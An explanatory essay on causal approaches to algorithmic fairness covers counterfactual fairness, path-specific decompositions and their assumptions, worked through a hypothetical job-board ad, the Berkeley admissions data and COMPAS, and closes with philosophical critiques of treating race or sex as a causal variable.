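Court rulings don't clearly settle the choice. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites two US Supreme Court cases as signs that judges already think in counterfactuals. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death-penalty case, the Court wanted evidence that race had played a part, not just a disparity in outcomes. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) applied a "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without the protected attribute.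 But the test alone doesn't determine what else about the person should change along with the attribute.

### Is it just demographic parity?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the causal test amounts to a much simpler one, demographic parity, and offers a theorem for each direction of the equivalence.

Every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, as long as background factors are distributed the same way in every group. Such a predictor gives a person the same chances whichever group the analyst assigns her to, so her chances depend only on her background factors. If those factors are distributed the same way in every group, the results are too.

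In the warehouse ad example, suppose interest follows a bell curve within each group, with an average of 40 among women and 50 among men and a standard deviation of 10 for both. The interest rule shows the ad to 31% of men and 7% of women, while the background rule shows it to 16% of each group.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for Berkeley, assuming no confounding. The university's overall gap would therefore fail the test even if every department treated men and women identically.

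Silva (2024), who helped devise counterfactual fairness, accepts this result in the simplest case but points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it doesn't hold in general. The result can fail when a system uses something that is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. Suppose people's family history determines both their ethnicity and the region where they were born, and an app recommends news about that region. Changing only a user's ethnicity would leave her region and her news the same, so the app passes the test. But ethnic groups would still see different news on average.

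The second theorem derives counterfactual fairness from parity, and this is the main point of dispute. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity, define its output as the person's background factor, and define a new predictor that outputs the same number. Changing the person's group has no effect on the new predictor, because the background factor stays fixed. The proof works only if the designer can invent the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with parity can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else specifies the model. Silva objects that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything in the real world.

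We can adapt Silva's counterexample to the warehouse ad. Suppose the board shows the ad to the most interested 16% of women and the most interested 16% of men, which satisfies parity. Maria's score of 53 is 1.3 standard deviations above the women's average, so she sees the ad. Whether she would also be in the top 16% as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the interest people would have as women and the interest they would have as men. If someone is *z* standard deviations above her own group's average, her position in the other group has an average of ρ*z* and a variance of 1 − ρ².

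| Correlation ρ | Chance that Maria would see the ad as a man |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0 | 16% |

The board passes only if ρ is 1, which is what we assumed when we used the equation that added 10 points for every man. We can't learn ρ from any data, even from an experiment that assigned gender at random, because nobody can observe the same person as both a man and a woman. In Silva's view, parity leads to counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions like this one.

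Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments show that parity does not determine how individuals are ranked. On the law-school data, rescaling predictions within each group achieved parity with a smaller error (about 0.92) than a model based on students' estimated knowledge (0.936). This is a good reason to use rescaling if parity is the only goal. But the two methods ranked the same students in very different orders, so a student's prospects could depend on which one the school chose.

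A company with a predictor that satisfies parity could use the second theorem to produce a causal model in which the predictor is also counterfactually fair. An auditor should therefore want independent reasons to believe the causal model.

### Which group test matches

Anthis and Veitch argue that the matching group test depends on how the bias got into the data. They describe three cases:

| Source of the bias | Example | Test equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
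|---|---|---|
| The records are wrong | Groups commit crimes equally often, but police record one group's crimes more | Demographic parity |
| The outcome affects who is in the data | Illness and wealth both make people likelier to have a laboratory test | Equalised odds: equal rates of positive predictions among people with the same actual outcome |
| Personal characteristics affect who is in the data | A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances | Calibration: the same prediction is equally reliable in every group |

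Conditional parity can also be the matching test, but only if the protected attribute has no remaining link to the variables it doesn't affect once the analyst holds the chosen characteristics constant.

One assumption behind these results is that nothing outside the model influences both the protected attribute and the other variables. Another, called faithfulness, is that causal effects don't cancel out exactly. Silva's counterexample achieves parity through such a cancellation, so it doesn't contradict Anthis and Veitch. Anthis and Veitch also suggest using existing group fairness tools to make predictors counterfactually fair, but a tool that achieves parity by cancelling effects may violate the faithfulness assumption that justified using it.

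The loss of accuracy can also disappear when the data are biased. Anthis and Veitch added artificial bias to a dataset on incomes. When the bias took the form of wrong records, a counterfactually fair model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77% against 83%) but slightly more accurate on the unbiased data (82% against 80%). The drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues found on MovieLens may therefore overstate the harm to users if some of the gender differences in the ratings came from unequal exposure rather than taste.

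For preferences, the most important assumption is that the link between the protected attribute and the outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that neither affects the other. This would hold for the warehouse job if men and women were equally interested and only the click log understated women's interest. Demographic parity would then be the group test that matches counterfactual fairness. If gender affects interest, the assumption fails, and Anthis and Veitch's results don't show which group test, if any, would match.

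## Can a gap be divided among its causal paths?

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of gender on a result, including influence through what people want. In a more selective approach, researchers classify each causal path from a protected attribute such as gender to the outcome as acceptable or unacceptable, then measure how much of the gap comes through each. They call the part that comes through chosen paths a path-specific effect. If the path through people's own interests is acceptable, a job board is responsible only for the rest of its gap.

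### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues sort causal paths by labelling the variables on them. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if the attribute can influence it along a path with no resolving variable. At Berkeley, someone who accepts that women and men may apply to different departments would label choice of department as resolving. Only an influence of gender that bypasses that choice would then count as unresolved discrimination by the university.

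A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences but that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's first name. A predictor *R* passes the test for a proxy *P* if setting the proxy to any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′.

Here "do" marks an intervention, such as sending employers identical applications under different names.

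The two labels go with opposite presumptions. Every path is a problem in the "skeptic viewpoint" unless a resolving variable justifies it, and every path is acceptable in the "benevolent viewpoint" unless it runs through a proxy. The viewpoints therefore differ on any variable that nobody has labelled. Suppose women log on to the job board later in the day because they look after children, and the employer's daily budget for the ad usually runs out by noon. A skeptic would object to the resulting gap in who sees the ad, and someone with the benevolent view would accept it.

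Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that statistics alone can't reliably detect unresolved discrimination, even after someone has labelled the resolving variables. They construct two causal models that generate identical data on the attribute, the features, the true outcome and the best possible prediction. The attribute affects the prediction only through the resolving variable in one model, but bypasses that variable in the other. Any test that uses only the data must give the same result for both, so an auditor also needs a causal diagram.

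### The 20 points on the job board

To measure each path, an analyst imagines changing a person's gender on one path but not on the other. Let *Y*(*g*, *I*(*h*)) be 1 if a person would see the ad when the board treats her as someone of gender *g* and her interest is what it would be under gender *h*, and 0 if she wouldn't. The two standard measures are

natural direct effect = E[*Y*(man, *I*(woman))] − E[*Y*(woman, *I*(woman))]

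natural indirect effect = E[*Y*(woman, *I*(man))] − E[*Y*(woman, *I*(woman))],

where E stands for the average over everybody. Nobody can be a man to the board and a woman in her own interests, so no log contains these mixed cases. But if no hidden factor links gender, interest and exposure, the analyst can calculate the averages from the original job-board figures:

| | Board treats them like women | Board treats them like men |
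|---|---|---|
| Women's interests | 16% see the ad | 23% see the ad |
| Men's interests | 27% see the ad | 36% see the ad |

The direct effect is 7 points (from 16% to 23%) and the indirect effect is 11 points (from 16% to 27%). They add up to 18 points, 2 short of the 20-point gap. The missing 2 points are the interaction from the earlier decomposition, and the causal interpretation doesn't remove it.

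Definitions differ in how they treat those 2 points. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) measures both effects from the same starting group, as above. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) measures the indirect effect starting from the other group. On the job board, that means keeping men's treatment and replacing men's interests with women's, which lowers the rate from 36% to 23%. The indirect effect is then 13 points, and the two effects add up to the full gap (7 + 13 = 20), but only because this definition counts the whole interaction as an effect of interests, which happens to favour the board.

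Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the diagram. An auditor who knew nothing about interest would have to draw a single arrow from gender to the ad, and all 20 points would count as direct. Adding variables such as location or past clicks could move some of the board's 7 points onto new paths, and someone would have to judge each new path.

Measuring paths separately can also uncover effects that cancel out. One version of the warehouse-job board passed the counterfactual test by subtracting the 10 points that being a man added to a person's interest. A path-by-path audit of that board would find a direct effect against men.

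Knowing the path helps in choosing a remedy, as *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) argues in the case of lending. If race affects a loan decision directly, the lender should correct its model. If race affects the decision through incomes and credit histories that past inequality has shaped, most of the gap would remain even if the lender stopped using race.

### Differences in background

Part of a gap may travel along neither path. Two ethnic groups may differ in average age, for instance, although ethnicity doesn't cause anyone's age. Zhang and Bareinboim published a decomposition in 2018 that adds a "spurious" part for such differences. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up to the gap, it is

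direct = E[*Y*(man, *I*(woman)) | woman] − E[*Y*(woman, *I*(woman)) | woman]

indirect = E[*Y*(man, *I*(man)) | woman] − E[*Y*(man, *I*(woman)) | woman]

spurious = E[*Y*(man, *I*(man)) | man] − E[*Y*(man, *I*(man)) | woman].

The word after each bar names the group whose background the average uses. The spurious part is the difference between actual men and actual women when gender is set to "man" for both, so it must come from their backgrounds.

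The spurious part can hide a large disparity. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) applied the decomposition to diabetes in a 2023 US health survey, comparing Black and Hispanic adults with white adults. The direct effect raised the minority rate by 5.7 percentage points, and the indirect effect through education, income, weight and exercise raised it by another 2.7. The spurious part lowered it by 5.2 points because the minority adults were younger. The total gap was therefore only 3.2 points, but it would be 8.4 without the spurious part.

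Similar mechanisms can produce overall gaps of opposite sign. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes a study of deaths in intensive care that compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia and Black with white patients in the United States. The mortality gap had opposite signs in the two countries, but decomposing it showed consistent mechanisms in both.

Counterfactual fairness ignores the spurious part, as the earlier example of regional news showed. A path-by-path analysis measures it, but someone still has to decide whether a job board may acceptably show fewer senior posts to a younger ethnic group. Age is harder to handle when it is the protected attribute. As *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, these effects compare two values of the protected attribute at a time, which suits categories such as gender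 but would require many comparisons for age.

### A recommender that keeps some of the influence

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, object to filters that remove all information about a user's sensitive features. They argue that a shopping site rarely offends anyone by recommending chopsticks to East Asian users, but that recommendations based on racial stereotypes can be offensive. They want to keep the influence of sensitive features on people's real interests and remove the rest.

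Their causal model gives each user two hidden lists of numbers. The "fair" list describes her interests, including those her background has shaped in acceptable ways. The "bias" list covers the other ways her sensitive features affect her record, such as through social stereotypes or an earlier recommender that showed certain items too often to people like her. Both lists influence which items she interacts with. The model is based on the skeptic viewpoint, so any influence of sensitive features that doesn't pass through the fair list counts as unfair.

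For a user whose sensitive features are *s*, the bias relative to some other value *s*′ is

E[*R* with *s*′ on the unfair paths and *s* on the fair path] − E[*R* with *s* on every path],

where *R* is her predicted response to an item. A recommender that uses only the fair list has no bias by this measure. The difficulty is learning that list, because nothing in a click log marks one taste as genuine and another as a stereotype.

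The missing information comes from users who report recommendations as unfair. A neural network takes each user's record and sensitive features and produces both lists. It learns to reconstruct the record from the two lists together and to predict the reported items from the bias list alone. The second task makes the bias list capture the unfair patterns. Most users report nothing, so the network learns to infer their bias lists from their records and sensitive features.

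During training, an adversary predicts the bias list from the fair list and the sensitive features. The network learns to make those predictions less accurate, in order to keep unfair information out of the fair list. The researchers then freeze the fair lists and train a new recommender on them alone.

The researchers tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and video-game ratings from Amazon, using simulated sensitive features. They had declared a quarter of each user's hidden numbers unfair, so these tests show whether the method can recover a division they had built in. A third dataset covered 8,896 LinkedIn users and their responses to job ads, with age, gender and education as the sensitive features. To protect privacy, the researchers generated artificial records that imitated the real ones. For this dataset, they used dismissed job ads as a substitute for reports of unfairness.

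| Recommender on LinkedIn | Accuracy: finding jobs that users responded to | Rate of "unfair" items in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sensitive features freely | 0.206 | 0.072 |
| Doesn't receive sensitive features | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| Removes all their influence | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Removes only the unfair paths | 0.202 | 0.065 |

Compared with the recommender that used sensitive features freely, the path-specific one lost less than 2% of its accuracy, while the one that removed all influence of those features lost 24%. But the path-specific recommender reduced the rate of "unfair" items by only 10%, compared with 18% for full removal. In theory, there is no bias when the two lists are known exactly, but much of it remained when the lists were estimated. On the film and video-game data, the reductions were smaller than the variation between random splits.

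The LinkedIn result is also weak evidence about fairness, because people dismiss job ads for many reasons, such as low pay or a long commute. Genuine reports would be better evidence, but users can report only what they see, so the 80 interested women who never saw the ad on the invented job board had nothing to report. The method is therefore better suited to removing offensive recommendations than to finding opportunities that users are never shown.

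### What a cut-off adds

Even a program that predicts correctly can widen a gap when it turns predictions into decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates this with a company that has been hiring 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. Its new program uses only each applicant's gender, predicts these chances correctly, and hires anyone whose chance is at least 50%. It therefore hires every man and no women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

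Plečko and Bareinboim measure what the cut-off adds with a quantity they call the margin complement. If *S* is a person's score and *t* the cut-off, it is

*M* = 1 − *S* if *S* ≥ *t*, and *M* = 0 − *S* otherwise.

For each man in the example, *M* is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and for each woman it is −0.49. The decision is *S* + *M* for everyone, so the gap in decisions is the gap in scores (2 points) plus the gap in *M* (98 points). If the score is the best possible prediction from the available data, and the causal diagram is right, the gap in scores provably matches the gap in real outcomes along each path. The analyst can then divide every path's contribution into a part that already exists in real outcomes and a part that the cut-off adds.

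Suppose that, as on the invented job board, 40% of men and 20% of women want a job, and that the board shows the ad to anyone with at least a 50% chance of applying. Interested men apply 52% of the time when they see the ad, interested women 48%, and uninterested people of either sex 10%. If everybody saw the ad, 26.8% of men and 17.6% of women would apply, a gap of 9.2 points. But only interested men meet the 50% threshold, so the board shows the ad to 40% of men and no women, a gap in exposure of 40 points.

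| Path | Inherited from people's behaviour | Added by the cut-off | Gap in who sees the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 points | 19.2 points | 20 points |
| Through interest | 8.4 points | 11.6 points | 20 points |
| Both | 9.2 points | 30.8 points | 40 points |

(The indirect figures use the version of the effect that makes the parts add up.) Interested men and women behave almost alike, but the small difference puts their scores on opposite sides of the cut-off and produces half the gap. In this example, the cut-off would add nothing if the board knew for certain who would apply, because every score would then be 0 or 1.

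This division raises a legal question that older definitions overlooked. In US law, an employer may use a criterion that disadvantages a protected group if the job requires it. This defence, called business necessity, failed in *Griggs*. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish weak necessity, under which a permitted path may carry only the inherited difference, from strong necessity, which also permits whatever the cut-off adds. Both parts must be zero on a forbidden path. If the path through interest is permitted in the example above, weak necessity allows 8.4 points and strong necessity allows all 20.

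Satisfying weak necessity can make targeting less accurate. The board could avoid adding to the gap by holding a lottery in which each person's chance of seeing the ad equals their chance of applying. The gap in exposure would fall to 9.2 points, but only 38% of the people who saw the ad would apply, compared with 52% under the cut-off. About half of the interested men and women would also not see the ad.

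Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to hypothetical decisions using real data. Using records from a Boston hospital, they supposed that the half of intensive-care patients with the highest predicted risk would get the closest monitoring. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to qualify, and the cut-off increased this disadvantage. Differences in health and background made Black patients more likely to qualify. Using US census data, they supposed that a government department gave a signing bonus to new employees it expected to earn more than $50,000. The direct effect of gender favoured men, and the cut-off again increased this advantage.

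The inherited part of a gap can still come from an algorithm, however. It is the gap in whatever outcome the data record, and for most recommenders that outcome is a click. If an earlier version of the job board showed the ad mostly to men, the resulting gap in clicks would count as inherited from the world, even though the board caused it.

### The accuracy lost by closing a path

Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate what each forbidden path costs in accuracy. In their simplest model, half the people are men, being a man adds α to the outcome directly and β to a mediator such as interest, and each unit of interest adds γ to the outcome. Closing the direct path raises the average squared error by

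α²/2.

Closing the indirect path as well adds a further

γ²β²/2 + αβγ + γ²σ²,

where σ² is how much interest varies among people of the same gender. The last term can be large, because a predictor that ignores interest altogether also loses sight of which women want the job.

*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* likewise reports that removing direct effects often reduces the disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. For a job board, this suggests that treating equally interested people alike will usually reduce accuracy less than ignoring their interests would. The loss attributed to each path again depends on the order in which the analyst removes the paths, and direct, indirect and spurious effects can be removed in six different orders.

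### When a model invents the whole person

An ordinary predictor adds only a prediction to existing data. A language model that writes a story about a 24-year-old woman may also invent her education, income and habits, so it can distort any link in the causal diagram. Plečko therefore replaces the real links with the model's in stages, first for the outcome, then for the mediators, then for the background variables, and measures how each effect changes.

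He tested ten open-weight models against three US surveys. Of the effects that put women or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage in reality, the models enlarged between 15% and 44% and reversed between 7% and 44%, depending on the model. In the survey on drug use, belonging to a minority had a direct effect of −3.8 percentage points on monthly marijuana use. When Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied the values for education, income and drug use, the direct effect was +4.3 points.

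Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, also remove chosen effects. In their main example, an analyst wants to generate fictional job applicants whose sex does not directly affect their employment or salary, but accepts differences that come through education. Their program fits a statistical model to real population data, removes the unwanted effects, draws a profile from the adjusted data and has the language model write a story around it. When they removed every effect, the remaining gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons across five outcomes and four language models. The language models had little opportunity to reintroduce a gap because the program gave them the main facts in advance.

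Users of this program must also choose a reference group, because removing every effect gives everyone that group's results. For example, they must decide whether women's invented salaries should match men's or men's should match women's. Users can't always choose permitted variables one at a time. If sex affects education and education affects employment, a user who permits the path through employment must also permit education, or make stronger assumptions, for the calculation to be reliable.

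### Who decides which paths are acceptable?

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* treats business necessity as a list of permitted paths. The attribute's effect on the prediction must be zero along any forbidden path. Along a permitted path, it must equal the attribute's effect on the real outcome, so that the system neither adds to the difference nor hides it. Permitting no paths leads to demographic parity, and permitting all of them leads to predictive parity, under which the same prediction is equally reliable in every group. These two standards normally conflict, and on this account the conflict is about which paths to permit.

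Plečko and Bareinboim apply this to COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether defendants will reoffend within two years. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they divide the gaps between non-white and white defendants:

| Source of the gap | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | about 0 points | 6.0 points |
| Through criminal record and current charge | 5.1 points | 7.7 points |
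| Differences in age and gender | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |

The direct effect is the clearest problem, since it appears in the predictions but the outcomes show no sign of it. Whether the second row is a problem depends on the list of permitted differences. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, an imaginary court permits only the differences in age and gender, so the 7.7 points that come through criminal records violate its ruling. In *Mind the Gap*, an imaginary court considering the same program also permits criminal records, and Plečko and Bareinboim report no concerning violation on that path. They describe the choice of list in the earlier paper as "arbitrary".

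Either court's position is defensible, because a criminal record helps predict reoffending but also reflects where the police patrol and whom they arrest. The decomposition doesn't show how much weight to give each consideration, and the researchers who develop these methods generally accept this. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as leaving institutions to decide which paths are admissible, and Okanović and colleagues call the choice of exceptions a matter of "substantive judgments".

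A more detailed diagram can make the judgement easier without replacing it. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen job applications, divides the indirect effect into one part that passes through job-relevant qualifications and another that passes through demographic proxies. This is more useful than a single indirect effect because an employer may have a good defence for one part and none for the other. But someone still has to decide which variables belong in each group, and *PopResume* acknowledges that the paths' interpretation depends on legal and social context.

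Labeling a path "preference" on a causal diagram also doesn't show whether it should be permitted. A path through a woman's own interest on the job board has the same shape as a path through other users' tastes on Breeze, so an analyst who permitted every path through preferences would excuse both gaps.

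## Which assumptions do the causal methods need, and what happens when they fail?

Dividing a gap into preferences and system bias takes assumptions as well as data. On the invented job board, the analysis attributed 11 or 13 of the 20 points to men's greater interest in the job. An analyst who reads those points as the effect of preferences relies on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means on the job board | Can data test it? |
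|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram | Interest affects who sees the ad, not the reverse, and no arrow is missing | Partly. Data can contradict a diagram but can't confirm it |
| No hidden common cause | Nothing unrecorded, such as distance from the employer, affects both interest and exposure | Only in extreme cases |
| No group-specific error | The records don't misjudge women's interest more than men's | Not from the same records |
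| Overlap | There are enough men and women at every level of interest | Yes, by counting them |
| Cross-world independence | A woman's interest is unrelated to how the board would treat her as a man with a given interest | No, not even with an experiment |

### When half the interested women are missing

So far, the example has assumed that an outsider knows exactly who wants the job. Suppose instead that the figures come from the board's own records, which identify every interested man but only half of the interested women. In reality, 400 men and 400 women want the job. The board wrongly treats 200 of the women as uninterested, so it shows the ad to only 5% of those 200.

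| | According to the records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Interested women | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, see the ad | 120 (60%) | 130 (32.5%) |
| Uninterested women | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, see the ad | 40 (5%) | 30 (5%) |
| All women who see the ad | 160 | 160 |

Men and women are equally interested, so interest explains none of the gap and the board's treatment explains all 20 points. The 11 or 13 points credited to preference came entirely from measurement error. An interested woman is less than half as likely to see the ad as an interested man, although the ratio calculated from the records is four-fifths. The error makes the board look much less biased than it is, unlike the noisy survey in the earlier example, which made an unbiased board look biased.

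An auditor can't detect the problem from the records, because they would be identical if only 200 women were interested. The auditor can still do a sensitivity analysis, recalculating the answer for different sizes of error. Each cell has two figures, one for each order of decomposition.

| Share of interested women recorded as interested | Women really interested | Points due to interest | Points due to treatment |
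|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 11 or 13 | 9 or 7 |
| 80% | 250 | 6.6 or 9.8 | 13.4 or 10.2 |
| 67% | 300 | 3.7 or 6.5 | 16.3 or 13.5 |
| 50% | 400 | 0 | 20 |

If the records list one in five interested women as uninterested, treatment becomes the larger source of the gap. To find out which row applies, the auditor could interview a random sample of the 800 women recorded as uninterested. About 6% of them would want the job if the second row is correct, and 25% if the last row is. The interviews would have errors too, but the auditor could probably still tell those two rows apart.

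### A hidden reason for both

A causal diagram can also get the direction of an influence wrong. Loftus (2024), in *Position*, points out that a model may predict equally well whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. On the job board, interest and exposure would be correlated if the board responded to men's interest, but also if earlier ads had made men interested. In the second case, the board would have produced some of the points credited to preference.

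The usual analysis of the Berkeley admissions data compares men and women within each department, which assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the statistician William Kruskal objected to this soon after the original study and showed that a factor such as applicants' state of residence could make the analysis wrong. Technical skills that matter to a particular department could be another such factor.

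*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for any hidden cause of this kind and asks what the figures for the six largest departments can still establish. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then every department *d* must satisfy

maxₛ P(applies to *d* and gets in | sex *s*) + maxₛ P(applies to *d* and is rejected | sex *s*) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose 60% of all men apply to one department and get in, while 60% of all women apply there and are rejected. If the department ignores sex, at least 60% of people must have a background it accepts, and at least 60% must have one it rejects. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so the department can't be ignoring sex.

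The Berkeley data are far below this limit, and the largest sum, for department C, is about 0.32. The researchers found no violation in a million random draws from the probabilities that fit the data. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable", whereas Bickel and colleagues had found no pattern of discrimination by the committees. The original study covered many more departments, but the researchers attribute their different conclusion to allowing for hidden causes.

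The researchers also give bounds, the full range of answers that the data allow. For the direct effect of being a woman in department *d*, they run from

P(*d*, admitted | woman) + P(*d*, rejected | man) − 1

to

1 − P(*d*, rejected | woman) − P(*d*, admitted | man).

For department A, the range is −84 to +80 percentage points. It is this wide because only 31% of the men and 6% of the women applied there, and the records don't show how the department would have treated everyone else.

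Sensitivity analysis gives a narrower answer by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden cause can be. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply it to predictions of law students' grades. They begin with a diagram in which no hidden factor links students' earlier grades with their admission-test scores, and use it to build a counterfactually fair predictor. They then suppose that a hidden factor does link the two, with a correlation up to some limit, and calculate how unfair the predictor could be in the worst case. An expert has to judge whether a correlation that strong is plausible. In the paper's tests, fairness deteriorated less for this predictor than for ordinary ones, even when the hidden link was strong.

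Another remedy is to compare several diagrams. Kilbertus and colleagues mention earlier work that enforced counterfactual fairness under a small number of competing models at once. This helps when experts disagree about a few arrows, but not when everyone has overlooked the same cause. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a simpler diagram that groups variables into clusters, which leaves the analyst fewer arrows to justify, although they still have to decide which cluster each variable belongs in.

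### Too few people to compare

To calculate what share of men would have got into Berkeley at the women's rates, an analyst needs a women's rate for every department. Only 25 women applied to department B, where 68% of them got in, and the calculation applies that rate to 560 men, a fifth of all the men. With so few women, chance could easily have moved their rate 18 points in either direction, which would move the calculated share by almost 4 points. The difference between the calculated share and the men's actual admission rate was only 7 points.

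If no women had applied to department B, the analyst would have had to guess their admission rate, either directly or with a statistical model. Overlap is easy to check when there are six departments, but much harder when preference is a long list of interests and few men and women share the same list. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that researchers have paid far less attention to overlap for effects that pass through a mediator than for total effects.

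### Two worlds at once

The direct effect of 7 points on the job board came from imagining people whom the board treats as men but who have the interests they would have as women. The calculation requires that

*Y*(man, *m*) is independent of *I*(woman) for every interest level *m*.

Here *Y*(man, *m*) is whether a person would see the ad if the board treated them as a man with interest *m*, and *I*(woman) is the interest they would have as a woman. Researchers call this the cross-world assumption because the two quantities belong to versions of the person's life that can't both happen. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) describes it as the most controversial assumption of its type.

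*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives an example of how cross-world independence can fail without an ordinary hidden common cause. The example is a hypothetical study of how much knee surgery improves quality of life by helping people walk faster. A certain gene makes people walk more slowly if they don't have the surgery and scar worse if they do, and scarring lowers quality of life. The gene doesn't affect walking among people who have the surgery, and it affects quality of life only through walking among those who don't, so it doesn't confound the two within either group. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are the ones who would scar badly with it, which violates the assumption.

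A more common failure occurs when gender affects something that in turn affects both interest and exposure. If women do more childcare, for example, that may make them less interested in shift work and also lead them to log on after the ad's daily budget has run out. Andrews and Didelez explain that, in general, the direct and indirect effects then can't be calculated, even if the board records who looks after children.

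They also report bounds that hold however badly the cross-world assumption fails, provided the other assumptions are right. On the job board, 20% of women are interested. The board shows the ad to 75% of interested men and 10% of uninterested men. If we treated the women as men but kept their own interests, the share who would see the ad could be as high as

min(0.20, 0.75) + min(0.80, 0.10) = 0.30,

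or as low as

max(0, 0.20 + 0.75 − 1) + max(0, 0.80 + 0.10 − 1) = 0.

In the high case, the board would show the ad to every interested woman if she were an interested man. In the low case, all interested women are among the 25% who would not be shown it. Subtracting the 16% of women who actually see the ad gives a direct effect between −16 and +14 points, so without the cross-world assumption we can't tell from the data whether this effect favours men.

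Such extreme cases are unlikely on a job board, so the values in the range are not all equally believable. Andrews and Didelez still recommend reporting the bounds to show how much of a precise answer comes from the assumptions. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives bounds of this kind for more complicated settings.

Some researchers instead assign each person an interest drawn at random from women's interests, rather than the interest she would have had as a woman. This avoids the cross-world assumption, and on the job board the answer is again 7 points. But it describes what would happen if interests were randomly reassigned across the population, not what would happen to any particular woman.

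### Can we change only a person's sex?

All these calculations also assume that it makes sense to change someone's sex or race in a model while keeping other things fixed. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this assumption, and not just because nobody can make the change. She thinks a category such as race consists of social practices and meanings, so many of its supposed effects are parts of it, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor.

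Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) applies her argument to a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers identical CVs under names such as Greg and Jamal. If race were only a surface trait, an employer who preferred Greg would merely be irrational, like one who preferred Katie to Claire. The experiment matters because the names carry a history, and a model that treats race as a switch leaves that history out. The objection therefore applies beyond algorithms to experiments like this one, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) observes that many people consider the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

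Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the objection to the Berkeley diagram. Separating a direct from an indirect effect requires modularity, the ability to alter one causal link without disturbing the others. They argue that sex doesn't meet this requirement, because many of its "effects" give sex its social meaning. If expectations about what women should study are part of what it means to be a woman in a society, then sex and choice of department aren't separate variables that a causal arrow can connect. They suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social group, and then debating which ways of acting on those features are wrong.

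Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* by comparing theories of race. People who deny that races exist have nothing to change in a model, and those who think society constructs race can't treat it as an isolated trait. That leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. They don't reject every use of counterfactuals, but they want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

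A common reply is to study perceived race or sex instead. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a CV. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) notes that this sometimes avoids the difficulty. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that researchers still need a theory of race, because people don't agree on what they perceive when they perceive it.

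Others defend causal models as modest tools. Loftus, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, compares them to classical mechanics, which is strictly false but good enough for steering a car. He adds that objections to using a variable for race at all apply equally to ordinary statistics, including demographic parity. But he accepts that critics can reasonably single out causal models when they object to the idea of changing race. Silva rejects the argument that if race has many components and no single intervention controls them all, then no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause.

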